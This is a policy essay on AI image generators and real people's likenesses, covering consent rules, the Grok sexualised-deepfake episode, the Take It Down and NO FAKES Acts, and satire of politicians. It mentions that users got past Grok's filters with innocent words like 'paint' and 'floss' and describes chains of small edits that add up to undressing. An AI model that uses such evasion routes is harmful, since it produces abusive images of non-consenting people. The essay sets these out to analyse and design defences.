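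The King request is harder. Under a consent rule, his estate's refusal would settle it, but would also block a history lesson or satire that California and New York would exempt. Sora's original exemption for historical figures was too permissive, since it allowed the videos that his daughter called foolishness. The use rule works best for the request as written. Under it, the model should decline to make realistic footage of a speech King never gave, but could offer an obviously drawn version. This protects viewers more reliably than it protects King's dignity, because a cartoon can demean him too. To protect both, a developer would also have to forbid degrading depictions, with an exception for satire.

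A model should generate the picture of Socrates in a café, since it would deceive nobody. The closest thing to a recorded wish from him is in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Crito asks how to bury him and Socrates replies that they may do it however they like, if they can catch him. A rule requiring consent would allow the picture only if the requirement expired some time after death, and either state's limit would be short enough.

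## Uploaded photographs of private people

A model given only a private person's name will usually invent a face, but an uploaded photograph gives it the real one. Newer tools can also keep that face consistent from picture to picture. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the image generators available by October 2026 in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. One of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent. This lets an illustrator tell a story with the same cast, but it also lets a harasser put a real colleague in a series of fake scenes that seem to confirm one another.

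The protections that developers have built for famous people don't much help a private person, such as a dentist. She has no agent to complain for her and probably won't leave an estate that would. Someone else may have posted the photograph, so she may not know it is online, let alone that a stranger has uploaded it to an image generator. The developer can judge the request only from the photograph, the prompt and what the user says.

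### OpenAI's changing answers

OpenAI has gone back and forth on whether to accept such photographs.

| Date | Product | Uploads showing real people | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Barred if they showed a realistic face, even the user's own | The ban itself |
| September 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Allowed | Content filters, and terms that required consent |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | Edits of adults allowed | Age classifier and content filters |
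| September 2025 | Sora 2 | Restricted if they showed a photorealistic person | Consent through a cameo instead |
| March 2026 | Sora 2 | Allowed after attestation | Stricter content filters and a watermark on shared videos |

When OpenAI lifted its first ban on uploaded faces, TechCrunch reported that users had missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos. A ban on faces is easy to enforce because the system only has to detect a face, but it blocks a user's self-portrait along with a stolen picture of an ex-girlfriend.

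In the March 2026 attestation, users declared that they had the right to upload the file and that the people in the picture had consented. OpenAI compensated for this weak check by filtering videos made from uploaded pictures more strictly than videos of people who had enrolled their own faces as Sora characters. That was sensible, since a developer that knows less about consent should allow less. But Sora closed 34 days later, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how often users lied or how well the stricter filters worked.

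OpenAI's written rules have at times required far more than its systems could check. Its July 2025 rule, for example, required explicit consent for edits. OpenAI could check whether a photograph seemed to show a child or whether the result contained nudity, but not whether a user's colleague had agreed to have their hairstyle changed in a photograph.

Taken literally, the rule also required a user to get a stranger's permission before erasing him from the edge of a beach photo. Many people must have broken it without thinking about it. A rule this broad lets the company punish almost any user after a complaint, but it does little to help the model decide which edits to refuse.

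### What happened with Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when a developer doesn't check consent and its content filters fail too. X users could have the @Grok account edit pictures from about April 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of the technology behind AI-made intimate images, cites a news report from that May about Grok removing women's clothes in public, so *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) dates the problem to at least seven months before it became a scandal.

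The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report under Canada's private-sector privacy law. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok a new image model that better preserved the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

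Users could also tag @Grok in a public thread and tell it what to change. The result appeared in the thread, so a woman's friends might see the fake before she did. Some users got past the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies say they became aware of the problem on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls in sexualised clothing, estimating their ages at 12 to 16.

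Nobody knows how many such images Grok made. The published figures count different things:

| Who counted | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| News reports cited by the Commissioner | By 8 January | More than 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour |
| News reports cited by the Commissioner | From 29 December | About 1.8 million sexualised images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised deepfakes, more than 23,000 of them showing children |
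| AI Forensics, a non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | More than half of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing |
| X Corp. | Up to 6 March | 126 posts removed after reports from users in Canada |

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* describes the 1.8 million as sexualised images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The hourly figure comes to 144,000 a day and the estimate of 3 million to about 270,000. These rates are close enough that the total was very likely in the hundreds of thousands or more. The figures don't measure how many of the people were real, or how many had agreed. AI Forensics counted people in "minimal attire", which could include an adult who wanted a beach picture of herself. Computer Weekly reported that 81% of the people in that group appeared to be women. About 2% of the whole sample looked 18 or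 younger, a group that may include some adults.

X Corp.'s figure of 126 posts does not show the total, because it includes only posts that Canadian users reported and the company then removed. xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in the standalone Grok app. The Commissioner concluded only that such images were present, which the companies did not deny, and took no position on the exact volume.

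### What xAI changed

X first put the responsibility on its users. It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in an early January statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to Grok's other versions on 14 January. Requiring a subscription may make an abuser easier to trace, but it doesn't establish that the woman in the picture agreed. The block came eleven days after the companies say they learned of the problem. If the nine-day estimate is roughly right, Grok generated about 200,000 more images on each of those days.

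In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from more than half to nearly 10% by 13–14 January. X Corp. said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner pointed out that the company never gave the number of violations it had started from, and that users could still make and share such images on X.

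xAI later told the Commissioner that it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and had stopped non-paying users from generating pictures in the Imagine tab of the standalone app.

### How regulators responded

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A Commission official said that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). Malaysia and Indonesia also acted (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026).

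Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in October. Ofcom said in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not reached even a provisional finding on them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but someone victimized in January still had no decision nine months later.

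Canada's commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished sooner. His report of 11 June found that X Corp. and xAI had broken the law by failing to obtain valid consent and by using people's information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

The Commissioner treated a fake picture of an identifiable person as that person's personal information, even though what it shows is false. The Commissioner held that the companies needed express consent because sexualised pictures are sensitive and can do serious harm, and because people who post holiday photos do not expect strangers to digitally undress them. The companies admitted that they had no process for getting this consent.

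The companies argued that users made the pictures, for personal and artistic purposes, and so bore the main responsibility. Dufresne answered that X Corp. and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and collected the photographs as part of a business. He accepted that checking consent might be "difficult or even impractical" on a social network or a free chatbot, but said the companies had created that difficulty themselves and so should have had safeguards that stopped Grok from making the pictures at all.

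This reasoning is persuasive for sexual images, and it gives developers a workable principle: they should not offer an edit that needs consent if they can't verify that consent. It doesn't extend to every upload, because the investigation covered only sexualised deepfakes and did not decide whether a user needs permission to add a party hat to a friend's photo. Its evidence came from public sources and the companies' written statements, so it is stronger on what the companies failed to do beforehand than on how well Grok's filters worked by June.

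Some of those failures were basic. X Corp. did not update its privacy assessment to cover the July 2025 image model until March 2026. xAI never assessed the @Grok account separately because it considered the account only another way to reach existing features, even though @Grok was the version that posted its results in public. xAI had also rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk.

Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show the safeguards worked. They refused, but accepted his other recommendations, including yearly outside audits. He left the case unresolved and told reporters he lacked the powers to enforce the law effectively, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

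### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became federal law on 19 May 2025, creates criminal offences for publishing intimate deepfakes and sets duties for the platforms that carry them.

It is a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an adult online without that person's consent if the publisher intends or causes harm. There are exceptions for matters of public concern and for what the person had already voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is under 18. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Consent to the making of a picture does not count as consent to its publication, but most upload forms do not distinguish between the two.

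The Act leaves a lot out. A digital forgery has to look authentic to a reasonable person, so a fake nude with a large "AI-generated" caption might not qualify. "Intimate" is defined by a 2022 federal law to cover nudity and sexual conduct but not ordinary swimwear, so many of the Grok pictures would fall outside the Act. The crime is publishing, so someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it to himself does not commit it.

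It may also be unclear who published a picture that @Grok posted on a user's instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the law does not define "knowingly" or "publish".

The duties on platforms began a year later. A platform must let people request the removal of intimate images of themselves, real or fake. It then has 48 hours to take down the image and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual.

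That statement is also an attestation, but here the law relies on the word of the person depicted. Trusting her seems better than trusting the user, because if she lies, a lawful picture is removed, but if a user lies about her consent, a fake nude of her may spread. However, the Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much, because it protects them when they take down a lawful picture in good faith.

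The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed several victims with real and AI-generated sexual images. He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He was sentenced to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and those offenses probably account for most of the sentence.

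The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). It has also sent warning letters to twelve companies whose "nudify" tools remove clothing from photographs, because the companies appeared to offer victims no way to request removal, though the FTC noted in the letters that this was not a formal finding. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which gives instructions for people whose requests platforms had ignored. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

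The Act gives victims no express right to sue, so they depend on the FTC and prosecutors. The 2022 law lets people sue over real intimate images, but whether it also covers fakes is unsettled, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. The Act mostly helps after publication, but a developer has to decide whether to make the picture at all.

### Four ways to check consent

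| Method | What it proves | Privacy cost | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The user claims to have permission | Almost none | Honest users who have not asked |
| Live selfie match | The person at the camera looks like the person in the photograph | A face scan | The dead, the absent and people whose looks have changed |
| Message to the person depicted | Whoever controls the phone number or account agreed | Contact details of someone who may not use the product | The dead, strangers and people who can't be reached |
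| Registry | Someone recorded a permission and its conditions | A searchable collection of faces | Everyone not enrolled, if absence counts as refusal |

A user can falsely attest to having rights and consent with one click. A false attestation gives the developer clear grounds to suspend the account later, but Grimm (2026), in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, examined moderation by Twitter, Pinterest and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and argued that the constant threat of suspension denied users a fair hearing. An attestation might work better if it named the edit, because "Has this person agreed to appear in swimwear?" is harder to click through than a general promise about rights and consent.

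A live selfie match suits people who edit pictures of themselves. The user turns their head in front of the camera, and the system compares the result with the uploaded photograph. If the photograph shows a friend who is in the same room, the friend could take the check instead. But a match shows only that the friend was there, not that they agreed to the edit, and a controlling partner can hold the phone up to someone's face. The check would also reject many people who want to repair childhood photographs of themselves.

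**A message** gives the person with the most to lose a say. A reliable address is hard to find, because a harasser can supply a second phone number of his own and approve the request himself. A social network has an advantage here, since it may already know which account belongs to the person in the photo. Meta could have sent a request to each person whose Instagram account a user tagged in Muse Image. It would also have needed to limit repeated requests, because sending a woman twenty messages asking her to approve a swimwear picture is itself harassment.

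A registry can hold detailed conditions, as Hutiri and colleagues propose for artists, but it suits private people badly. The system has to check every uploaded face against the registry, including the faces of people who have never heard of it. If 5% of adults enrol and the system treats absence as refusal, it will turn down pictures of the other 95%. If it treats absence as permission, the registry is an opt-out that protects only the 5%.

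Records attached to a photograph can't establish that the people in it consented. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), a paper on licensed likenesses, includes a sample provenance record that names the photograph's copyright holder and carries a valid signature, but has no entry for the consent of anyone pictured. An employer can own a staff portrait even if the employee never agreed to an AI version of it. Asking for verification is a useful third option in the paper's tests, besides allowing or blocking a request.

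None of these checks applies to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Wu and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, for instance, accepts up to ten reference images and operates outside any hosted service's moderation. Checks in mainstream products still matter, because the abuse involving Grok spread through a button that anyone on X could press.

### Restoring, retouching and removing

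Most edits of other people's photographs do not need the consent of everyone pictured. Suppose a man uploads a torn picture of his parents' wedding in 1962 and asks the model to repair it. Half the guests are dead and he can't name the rest, so he can't ask them all for permission, and the repair shows nobody doing anything they didn't do. The greater risk is that the model fills the tear with invented details, such as a guest's nose, so it should tell him which parts of the picture it made up.

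Removing a bystander is an even clearer case. The edit takes the stranger's likeness out of the picture, which probably suits him. To ask his permission, the user or the developer would first have to find out who he is, and identifying a stranger from his face invades his privacy more than the edit does. The exception is an edit meant to deceive, such as erasing a witness from a photograph of a car accident before sending it to an insurer. The witness's consent would not make that edit honest.

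When a user edits a group photograph, it matters whom the edit changes. A user shouldn't need permission from all forty colleagues in a picture to replace the grey sky behind them. If the user makes one colleague look drunk, however, the edit depicts that person in a new way, and the other thirty-nine have no bearing on whether it is acceptable. Image models sometimes redraw faces the user never mentioned, but a developer can reduce this by copying the original faces back into the finished picture.

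A developer can therefore match the consent check to the edit. Repairs and background changes need no check, and an attestation is enough for a party hat or a haircut. Edits that undress someone, or make them convincingly appear to say something, need that person's confirmation. The filters would still misclassify some edits, and someone will find even a party hat humiliating. But requiring the person's confirmation for every upload would block the wedding photo, and an attestation alone would not prevent what happened on X.

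### The colleague in swimwear

The answer to the second test request depends as much on the version of each policy as on the policy.

| Policy | Version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | The colleague must confirm | Refuse until they do |
| Consent rule | The user's attestation is enough | Allow after one click |
| Category rule | Extra protection for celebrities | Allow |
| Category rule | Extra protection for under-18s | Allow if the colleague looks adult |
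| Category rule | Extra protection for women | Refuse for a woman, allow for a man |
| Use rule | No nudity or sexual acts | Allow |
| Use rule | No revealing edits of real people without consent | Refuse |

The model should refuse. The picture could humiliate the colleague, and she would have little recourse under the Take It Down Act because it isn't nude. An attestation isn't enough, since the users most likely to do harm are also the most willing to lie. The user loses little, because the model can put the swimsuit on an invented person if they want to see how it looks.

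Some of the refused requests will be innocent. A swimming club might want matching costumes in its team photo, or two friends might want to edit a photo of themselves as a joke. They could confirm through a live match or a message if the developer offers either, and should be refused if it doesn't. An adult who wants to see themselves in swimwear needs only the live match.

The system also has to enforce the refusal over a whole conversation. A user might ask for a beach background, then a sleeveless top, then a shorter one, and no single step would look like undressing. Wu and colleagues recommend testing image editors on such sequences instead of on single prompts. One remedy is to compare each result with the photograph the user first uploaded, so that the system judges the combined effect of the edits.

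## Satire and political speech about living public figures

Satire is often most valuable when its target would refuse permission, so a strict consent rule would let powerful people veto the pictures that mock them.

People can mistake realistic fakes for evidence. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office cited a faked recording of a Baltimore school principal in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). In the recording, which spread in January 2024, he seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and went on leave, and police didn't charge the school's athletic director over it until April. Nobody presented that recording as satire, but someone who makes a similar clip of a senator can call it a joke after people object.

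### What American courts protect

The First Amendment limits what American legislatures and courts can forbid, but a private developer may still refuse to generate pictures that the law protects. First Amendment cases are still a useful guide, because judges have spent decades distinguishing mockery from false claims.

The leading case on parody began with a fake Campari advertisement in *Hustler* magazine in 1983. The television preacher Jerry Falwell appeared in it to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The ad carried a small-print warning at the bottom not to take it seriously. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take the ad as fact, but awarded Falwell $100,000 for emotional distress and another $100,000 in punitive damages, half owed by the magazine and half by its publisher, Larry Flynt.

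The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Falwell's award for emotional distress in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that public figures can't recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Falwell's lawyers asked for an exception for "outrageous" material, but the Court refused because the exception would let jurors punish speech according to their own tastes.

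Someone who asks a model for footage of an invented event already knows that the event is invented, so the half of this test that concerns the speaker's knowledge rarely distinguishes one request for generated pictures from another. The result depends almost entirely on whether viewers would take the footage as a claim about what happened. A model can often estimate that from the finished picture, though it can't see the caption a user will add or who will read it.

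Courts use a different test when a celebrity invokes the right of publicity against someone selling their likeness. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The California Supreme Court asked whether the likeness was raw material for something new or the "sum and substance" of the work. It ruled against the artist because his drawing, though skilful, was a literal portrait. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might have passed the test.

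A model could roughly judge how much a work adds to a person's likeness. A picture of a senator in stage makeup being fired from a cannon adds a good deal to the senator's face, and a plain portrait adds almost nothing. But the model can't tell whether the user will print the result on T-shirts. More seriously, the test doesn't detect deception. A plain portrait misleads nobody, while a convincing fake video of a senator taking a bribe might involve plenty of original writing and staging.

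### California's election-deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. It used an AI copy of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such videos should be illegal. In September he signed two bills about them, and Kohls sued.

One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted the distribution of deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election. It covered fakes that were "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label, but the label's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, so on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen.

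In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. Because the law singled out political speech by its content, California had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and it couldn't. Also in August 2025, he struck down the companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He decided that case on the narrower ground that federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

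Mendez was judging statutes, so a model couldn't answer his question about less restrictive laws from a prompt. But his objection also applies to badly worded policies. Most good political satire is likely to harm its target's reputation, so a safety monitor that applied California's wording would refuse the request for the clown.

### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The NO FAKES Act is a consent rule with an exception for satire. The version before the U.S. Senate, S. 4591, is the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The details below come from the text the Judiciary Committee reported to the full Senate on 24 June 2026.

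The bill would give every individual a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. People could license this right during their lives but not sell it outright. A licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and could last at most ten years for an adult or five for a minor. A minor's licence would also need a court's approval. Heirs would have the right for ten years after a death, and could renew it for up to 70 years if they kept using the likeness.

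People would be liable only if they made a replica available to the public and either knew that the person depicted hadn't authorised it or deliberately avoided finding out. A user who generated a replica of a senator and showed it to nobody would not be liable.

Under the bill, a company would be liable for offering a tool only if it designed the tool primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, if the tool had little other commercial use, or if the company marketed it for that purpose. A general image generator would presumably meet none of these conditions. The bill would therefore leave a developer free to fulfil the clown request, and most of the legal risk would fall on the user who posted the picture.

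The bill exempts replicas used in news reports, in documentaries and biographies, and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", provided the use is "consistent with the public interest". It also exempts fleeting appearances and advertisements for exempt works. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

Under the bill, a documentary may fictionalise some of its story, but it loses its exemption if the replica creates a false impression that the footage is authentic. The satire exemption has no such condition, so a realistic joke might qualify even if some viewers believed it. But the satire must be "bona fide", which the bill doesn't define, and a court could decide that a clip designed to fool everyone doesn't meet that requirement.

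A disclaimer wouldn't be a defence, because the right protects people's control over their voice and appearance. A singer whose cloned voice appears on an unauthorised record has lost that control even if the sleeve carries an AI label. A label might still help a documentary maker show that the film gave no false impression, but it couldn't replace permission where no exemption applied.

### How a target could get satire removed

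The person depicted wouldn't need to go to court first. The bill would set up the following process for platforms:

1. **Notice.** The person, or someone acting for them, sends a signed complaint that identifies the clip. They must state in good faith that they didn't authorise it and that no exemption applies. An electronic signature is enough.
2. **Removal.** To keep its protection from liability, the platform takes the clip down as soon as is practical. Sites built around user uploads must also remove matching copies that people upload later.
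3. **Counter-notice.** The user who posted the clip can object, but has to sign on paper in front of a notary. They must explain, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. **Restoration.** The platform may put the clip back, but not until at least 14 days after it receives the counter-notice. If the person depicted sues, the clip stays down.

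These delays matter most during campaigns. Suppose the bill had been in force and a senator's campaign had complained about a clown video on 20 October 2026. If the user had found a notary and replied two days later, the platform could have restored the video on 5 November at the earliest, two days after the midterm elections. The platform could also have left the video offline, because the bill has no penalty for failing to restore lawful satire.

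An anonymous satirist would also risk being identified. After sending a notice, the complainant could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to name the user, and the clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order. The complainant would have to swear to use the name only to protect rights under the Act, but a council employee who mocks the mayor might still reasonably fear for their job.

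The bill sets minimum damages, and the injured person could claim their actual losses instead if those were larger.

| Who is liable | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual who posts an unauthorised replica | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the process | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that didn't | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
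| Anyone who sends a knowingly false notice or counter-notice | $25,000 per notice |

The last penalty gives satirists some protection, because a complainant who never considered the satire exemption would count as having lied. But the penalty also applies to counter-notices, and a satirist would have to sue to collect it. The rules on legal fees also favour the complainant. A satirist who lost would pay the other side's lawyers, while one who won could recover fees only if the lawsuit had been brought in bad faith.

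### The dispute in the Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, as Donaldson (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight. Although they let the bill through, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). The recording industry's trade association, the RIAA, was more enthusiastic, and its *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) cited support for the bill in the White House's legislative framework for AI.

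On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz did so, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story reported that he worried it might cover satire from sites like *The Onion* or the AI videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech and targeted scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

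*The Onion* would probably win most lawsuits under the NO FAKES Act, because its written articles aren't digital replicas and its videos have an obvious claim to the satire exemption. Satire is more vulnerable before a case reaches court. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the bill would make lawful satire easier to suppress. The takedown process supports that argument, since a target can start it with an online form but the satirist needs a notary to answer. A well-known publisher has lawyers to handle this, but a student may just accept the video's removal.

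Blackburn's comparison with scams is fair for many replicas, such as a cloned voice used to ask a grandmother for bail money. It doesn't address Cruz's objection, because the bill covers far more than scams. A narrower bill could require evidence of deception or commercial use before a platform had to remove a politician's likeness. That would give performers less control than they want over replicas that are neither deceptive nor commercial.

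### How a joke loses its context

Kohls put the word "parody" in the title of his Harris video. Elon Musk then shared the video on X without that word, and his post received more than 100 million views. Musk made clear two days later that it was a parody. Until then, viewers could see real campaign footage and hear Harris's cloned voice with nothing in the post to signal a joke.

This happens easily because a caption isn't part of the file. When someone downloads a clip and posts it elsewhere, the title, the satirist's name and the replies are left behind. Cropping a screenshot can also remove a label in the corner. Only what is in the picture or on the soundtrack is likely to reach the next viewer.

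Some people mistake satire for news, though the evidence on how many is limited. In "Too many people think satirical news is real" (2019), Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen described a six-month survey in which more than 800 Americans judged claims from widely shared false stories. At least 15% of Republicans confidently believed eight of the 23 claims from the *Babylon Bee*, a conservative satire site. Democrats were more likely to believe claims from *The Onion*, and almost one in eight was certain that a story about Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway was true. Respondents judged the claims apart from the original articles, so the results are better evidence of how people judge jokes without their context than of what regular readers of either site believe.

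Viewers can also recognise a comedian and still misunderstand the joke. In "The Irony of Satire" (2009), Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam showed 332 students a clip of Stephen Colbert, a liberal comedian who played a conservative pundit. Conservative and liberal students found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. Labelling the clip as comedy wouldn't have corrected this misunderstanding.

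Video may not be uniquely persuasive. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed deepfakes of invented political scandals to a representative sample of Americans, and reported in 2021 that nearly half of viewers were convinced. The videos were about as convincing as text headlines or audio about the same scandals. Today's videos are much more realistic, so they may now be more persuasive than text or audio. Even so, a policy that bars fake footage of a senator but allows believable fake quotations would leave an easy way to deceive people.

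### Simple rules and where they fail

A developer could allow cartoons of politicians and refuse anything photorealistic. A system can check this fairly reliably, and the rule leaves satirists a form they have used for centuries. But it blocks images that would deceive nobody, such as a photorealistic senator juggling on the moon, and allows some drawings that would deceive people. For example, American federal courts generally ban cameras during criminal trials, so news programmes show sketches instead. A fake courtroom sketch of a senator pleading guilty would look the way viewers expect a real one to look.

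Another option is to allow photorealism when the scene is plainly impossible. This permits the juggling senator, but an absurd picture can come with a believable lie. In September 2025 Trump posted a fake video of two Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries. A cartoonish sombrero and moustache on Jeffries made the mockery obvious to anyone watching, but someone who only listened would have heard a copy of Schumer's voice saying that nobody liked Democrats any more.

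The word "impossible" also excludes too much. A senator could dress as a clown, and in 2000 Rudy Giuliani, then the mayor of New York, appeared in a comic video in a dress and wig while Trump nuzzled his neck. The test should be whether viewers would believe the scene, which also depends on who is in it and how it is filmed.

A visible label restricts the satirist less than a refusal does, but its wording matters. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a generated video of Schumer saying "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. He had said those words in an interview with a news site, but the footage was fake. A small label disclosed the use of AI but did not specify which part was invented. Viewers might have wrongly concluded that the quotation was fake, or that Schumer had said it on camera with a smile.

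A label that identifies a joke may work better than other warnings. In two experiments published in 2019, Garrett and Poulsen put different warnings on false political posts. Telling readers that the publisher described itself as a source of humour reduced belief in the posts, while warnings from fact-checkers or other users had no detectable benefit. A developer could write "satire" inside the frame, where it is less likely to be lost than in a caption. Someone can still crop it out, so the label shouldn't be the only thing that keeps a fake resignation from looking real.

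A developer would do better to refuse realistic fakes about voting all year, such as a candidate announcing their withdrawal or an official giving the wrong polling date, than to apply stricter rules to all political satire before elections. A fake released on the last weekend leaves little time for a correction, but voters also have the most use for satire before an election, and campaigns are long. In California, 120-day windows before the 2026 primary on 2 June and the general election on 3 November would have covered 240 of the 274 days from 2 February to the second vote. A developer with users worldwide would nearly always have an election approaching somewhere.

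### Judging the picture without its caption

All of these rules use a visible feature as a proxy for what viewers will believe. A safety monitor could estimate that belief more directly by checking whether a stranger who saw the finished file, without the prompt or caption, would think the event had happened. If so, the monitor would check whether the mistake could harm someone or affect a decision such as a vote.

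Under this approach, a model would refuse to make Kohls's video as he posted it, because the video combined a convincing copy of Harris's voice with real footage. The model could still write the script, or make a cartoon of Harris with a voice that nobody would mistake for hers. Either would keep most of Kohls's jokes and remove the material that let the video pass as an actual advertisement.

The drawback is that some excellent satire depends on close imitation. When Tina Fey played Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live* in 2008, she wore Palin's hairstyle and glasses and repeated some of her real answers almost word for word. Many people later credited Palin with Fey's line about seeing Russia from her house. A model that followed this rule would refuse to make the same sketch with Palin's own face and voice, so the user would have to hire an impressionist or settle for a broader joke.

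Monitors will also misjudge what strangers believe. A joke that is obvious in Ohio may not be in Jakarta, and a system trained mostly on American politics may treat an ordinary Indonesian campaign costume as absurd. When a monitor is unsure, it can have the model exaggerate the scene rather than refuse, which does little harm to an honest joke.

### The senator as a clown

Under a strict consent rule, a model would refuse to depict a living public figure as a clown without that person's permission. If the rule covered only realistic replicas, the model could produce a drawing but not a photorealistic image. An exemption for satire, like the one in the NO FAKES Act, would allow the photorealistic image too.

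Under a category rule, the answer depends on whether the developer treats fame as a reason to block a likeness or to allow it. In 2023, OpenAI would have tried to stop DALL·E 3 from making the picture of the senator, but its March 2025 policy would have allowed the picture unless the senator had opted out. A use rule allows it because hardly anyone would mistake it for a real event and mocking a politician isn't harassment.

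The model should make the picture, including a photorealistic version, and the senator shouldn't be able to opt out of it. But the model should decline to make shaky phone footage of the senator slumped drunk at a child's birthday party in smudged clown make-up, and offer a cartoon of the party instead. The scene could easily have happened, and a clip of it could end the senator's career before anyone checked whether it was real.

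The same answer should apply to a town councillor, but a model can't draw her from her name, so her critics have to upload a photograph. A developer that requires consent for edits of uploaded faces would therefore give her a veto that the senator doesn't have. The developer could fix this by exempting obvious satire of people who hold public office. The model would then have to take the user's word that the woman in the photograph is a councillor and not an ex-girlfriend, unless the user can point to evidence such as her page on the council's website. If the user can't, the model could still draw an invented councillor in a clown suit, and residents who know about the planning dispute would probably get the joke.

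## Building each policy into a model

A developer that wants its model to draw senators as clowns but refuse to put colleagues in swimwear can implement that policy by training the model on it and putting checks around the model. Some facts, such as whether a colleague agreed to the image, have to come from outside the model.

### One request through ChatGPT Images 2.5

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's holiday photo to ChatGPT and asks it to change the clothes to swimwear. The system card that OpenAI published for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 describes four stages:

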